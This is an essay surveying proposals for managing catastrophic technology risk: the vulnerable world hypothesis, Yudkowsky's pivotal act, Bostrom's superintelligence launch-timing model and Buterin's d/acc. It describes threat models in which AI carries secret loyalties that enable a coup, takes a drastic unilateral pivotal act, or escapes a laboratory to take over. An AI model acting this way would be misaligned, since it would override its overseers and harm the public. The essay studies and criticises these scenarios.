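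Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the argument, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for individuals and small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger more seriously. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and sand of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start one that might burn the whole surface. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows why the absence of past disasters is weak evidence that no such discovery is possible.

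Nielsen strongly dislikes the freedom tag and asks whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it can detect preparations for a catastrophe while leaving people with as much freedom and privacy as they have now. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight and no competition, because this means designers have barely tried to do better.

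There are early examples of safety checks that limit what information they reveal. A DNA supplier can use encryption that lets software compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without revealing either one. Similarly, a nuclear inspector could confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, wants such limits to come from mathematics or physics wherever possible, because trusted authorities are another single point of failure. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system this way.

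He also thinks it is a mistake to look for one permanent solution, because the world's vulnerability changes with its technology and institutions, and the problem of safety returns with each new technology. His model is fire safety. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on measures such as better materials, alarms and inspections, rather than trying to invent a safe match. This is a good case for permanent effort, but an uncontrolled fire usually destroys only a building or a town, which people can rebuild.

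### One AI project to stop the others

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once looked to AI itself for the safeguard. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) argued that if one careful group learned to control very advanced AI, a less careful group would build an uncontrolled one soon afterwards. The first group would therefore have to carry out a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was to have the AI build tiny machines that destroy the specialized chips needed for AI, which he offered to show the scale of action required, not as a plan. He also thought that any AI capable of such an act would be dangerous, so the act would carry a serious one-time risk. By 2025 he was arguing for an international halt instead.

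A pivotal act resembles the preventive war that some Americans wanted while only their country had the atomic bomb. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Other companies and governments would feel threatened by a laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force, and would race it, spy on it or attack it first. Its staff would have trouble trusting one another with such power. Critch accepted that the world may need to stop dangerous projects, but denied that one company must therefore do it. A company could instead use its AI to demonstrate the danger in public and help governments agree on rules.

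Under the rule for waiting, the threat of a pivotal act could make rivals more reckless. Suppose a rival cares only about its own survival and considers a forced shutdown as bad as the disaster. If the risk of launching falls by a tenth each year and the rival sees a 1% chance a year of a shutdown, it will launch once the risk falls to about 9%. If the threat raises the yearly chance of a shutdown to 10%, it will launch once the risk falls to 50%.

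Better safety techniques may not help with such a rival. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors should be willing to take larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger. If a technique cuts the risk from launching from 20% to 10%, a developer willing to accept a 15% risk will launch at once instead of waiting.

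If the first group succeeds, it will have more power than any government, and people will have to trust it to give that power up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this would be more dangerous than an ordinary concentration of power. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that can do their work would remove that check. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. Somebody could train secret loyalties into AI that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AI best able to plan attacks, hack and design weapons.

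A project planning a pivotal act would need a lead over its rivals, because the plan works only while nobody else has an equally capable AI. That lead could grow very quickly. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that the first laboratory whose AI starts to improve itself could, in effect, move many years ahead. If AI speeds up the laboratory's research tenfold and the nearest rival is a year behind, the laboratory will have made ten ordinary years of progress by the time the rival reaches the same point.

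Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent institutions. Sharing capabilities would make a pivotal act much harder, since any of these institutions could object. Reducing the risk of a coup therefore means giving up some of the speed and secrecy that Yudkowsky's plan relied on.

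### When to launch superintelligence

Superintelligence might also be a safeguard without attacking anyone. Bostrom (2026) suggests that it could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and cure most diseases. Launching it would then end many dangers at once, in exchange for one large risk. His analysis of when to do so counts only the lives of people now alive. They die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, and he assumes that a successful launch would cut this to 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. A failed launch kills everyone. The best time to wait, in years, is then

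t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| How fast the risk falls | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
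|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short because so many people die of other causes in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when the risk that everyone dies is still about 19%. If it starts at 80%, the best launch time is later, but the remaining risk is the same.

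A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would get a very different answer, because individual deaths would not count against waiting. If other causes posed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and launching removed it, this planner would wait about 38 years in the same case and launch at a risk of about 1%. Whether it is right to accept a 19% risk or a 1% risk therefore depends mainly on whether people not yet born count.

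Bostrom's refinements change the figures less than this. He discounts future years by 3%, counts life after a successful launch as twice as good, and assumes that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. In the same case, the wait is then 8.4 years and the risk at launch is 20.6%. A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence would matter more. In one scenario, where the system already exists and starts with a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if such a breakthrough has already cut deaths to the level a successful launch would bring.

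Another version adds safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone has about a 33% chance of passing five tests in a row. Even tests this weak help somewhat. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, the launch comes two years earlier and the risk rises slightly, because good results make further delay less worthwhile.

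He advises moving quickly until the system exists and then being ready to slow down. He prefers a pause by the leading developer to one that governments enforce, because the leader's pause ends when a competitor catches up. He puts the current lead at only a few months, which limits how useful such a pause would be. He warns that enforcing a longer one would take a powerful control apparatus and could push the future toward totalitarianism, the same danger he saw in worldwide policing.

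Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Critics in the online discussion object that living people also care about what happens after they die, and that many would not trade humanity's future for a chance of a longer life. Bostrom answers that he does not endorse the paper's ethical view as a whole and examined it as one part of a more complicated view. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it means nobody should take the results as a recommendation.

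Another critic points out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death. If a few powerful people had an AI that obeyed only them, they could dominate everyone else permanently. Under the model, this would count as a success as long as people stayed alive and healthy. Davidson and colleagues' work on coups suggests this is a serious omission. Including such outcomes would lengthen the waits whenever a delay gave people time to spread control more widely.

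### Many defences instead of one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts any plan that depends on one group having overwhelming power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and that work without an authority deciding who deserves protection. Examples include cleaner indoor air, rapid vaccines and software with proofs of correctness.

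The idea overlaps with what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier bomb-making. Nielsen notes that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make such choices profitable. Someone who filters the air in a shop pays the whole cost, but many of the people the filtering protects never enter the shop. Nielsen suggests exploring a tax on the dangers AI creates, similar to a carbon tax.

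If one decentralized defence fails, the others still work, and nobody can seize them all at once. Many, like cleaner air, are also useful in ordinary years.

Local defences work best when the damage from a successful attack stays local. If 10,000 towns are attacked and each has a 99% chance of stopping the attack, about 100 towns suffer. If one successful attack would kill everyone, the chance that all 10,000 defences hold is practically zero. Even if each defence works 99.99% of the time, the chance is only 37%. Worldwide policing would also have to stop every attack, so this calculation does not by itself favour a central system.

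An epidemic falls between these extremes, because a virus has to keep spreading to new people. Defenders can miss some infections and still stop it, provided each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. They could not afford a single failure against an AI that could take over the world after escaping from one laboratory, or an experiment that could destroy the planet. Bostrom similarly argues that developing defences first can protect people for some years, but is not enough if attacking is still easier than defending once both technologies are mature.

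Buterin accepts that superintelligence is the hardest case for his approach. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he preferred to start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its AI computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new digital signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines and leave another's running.
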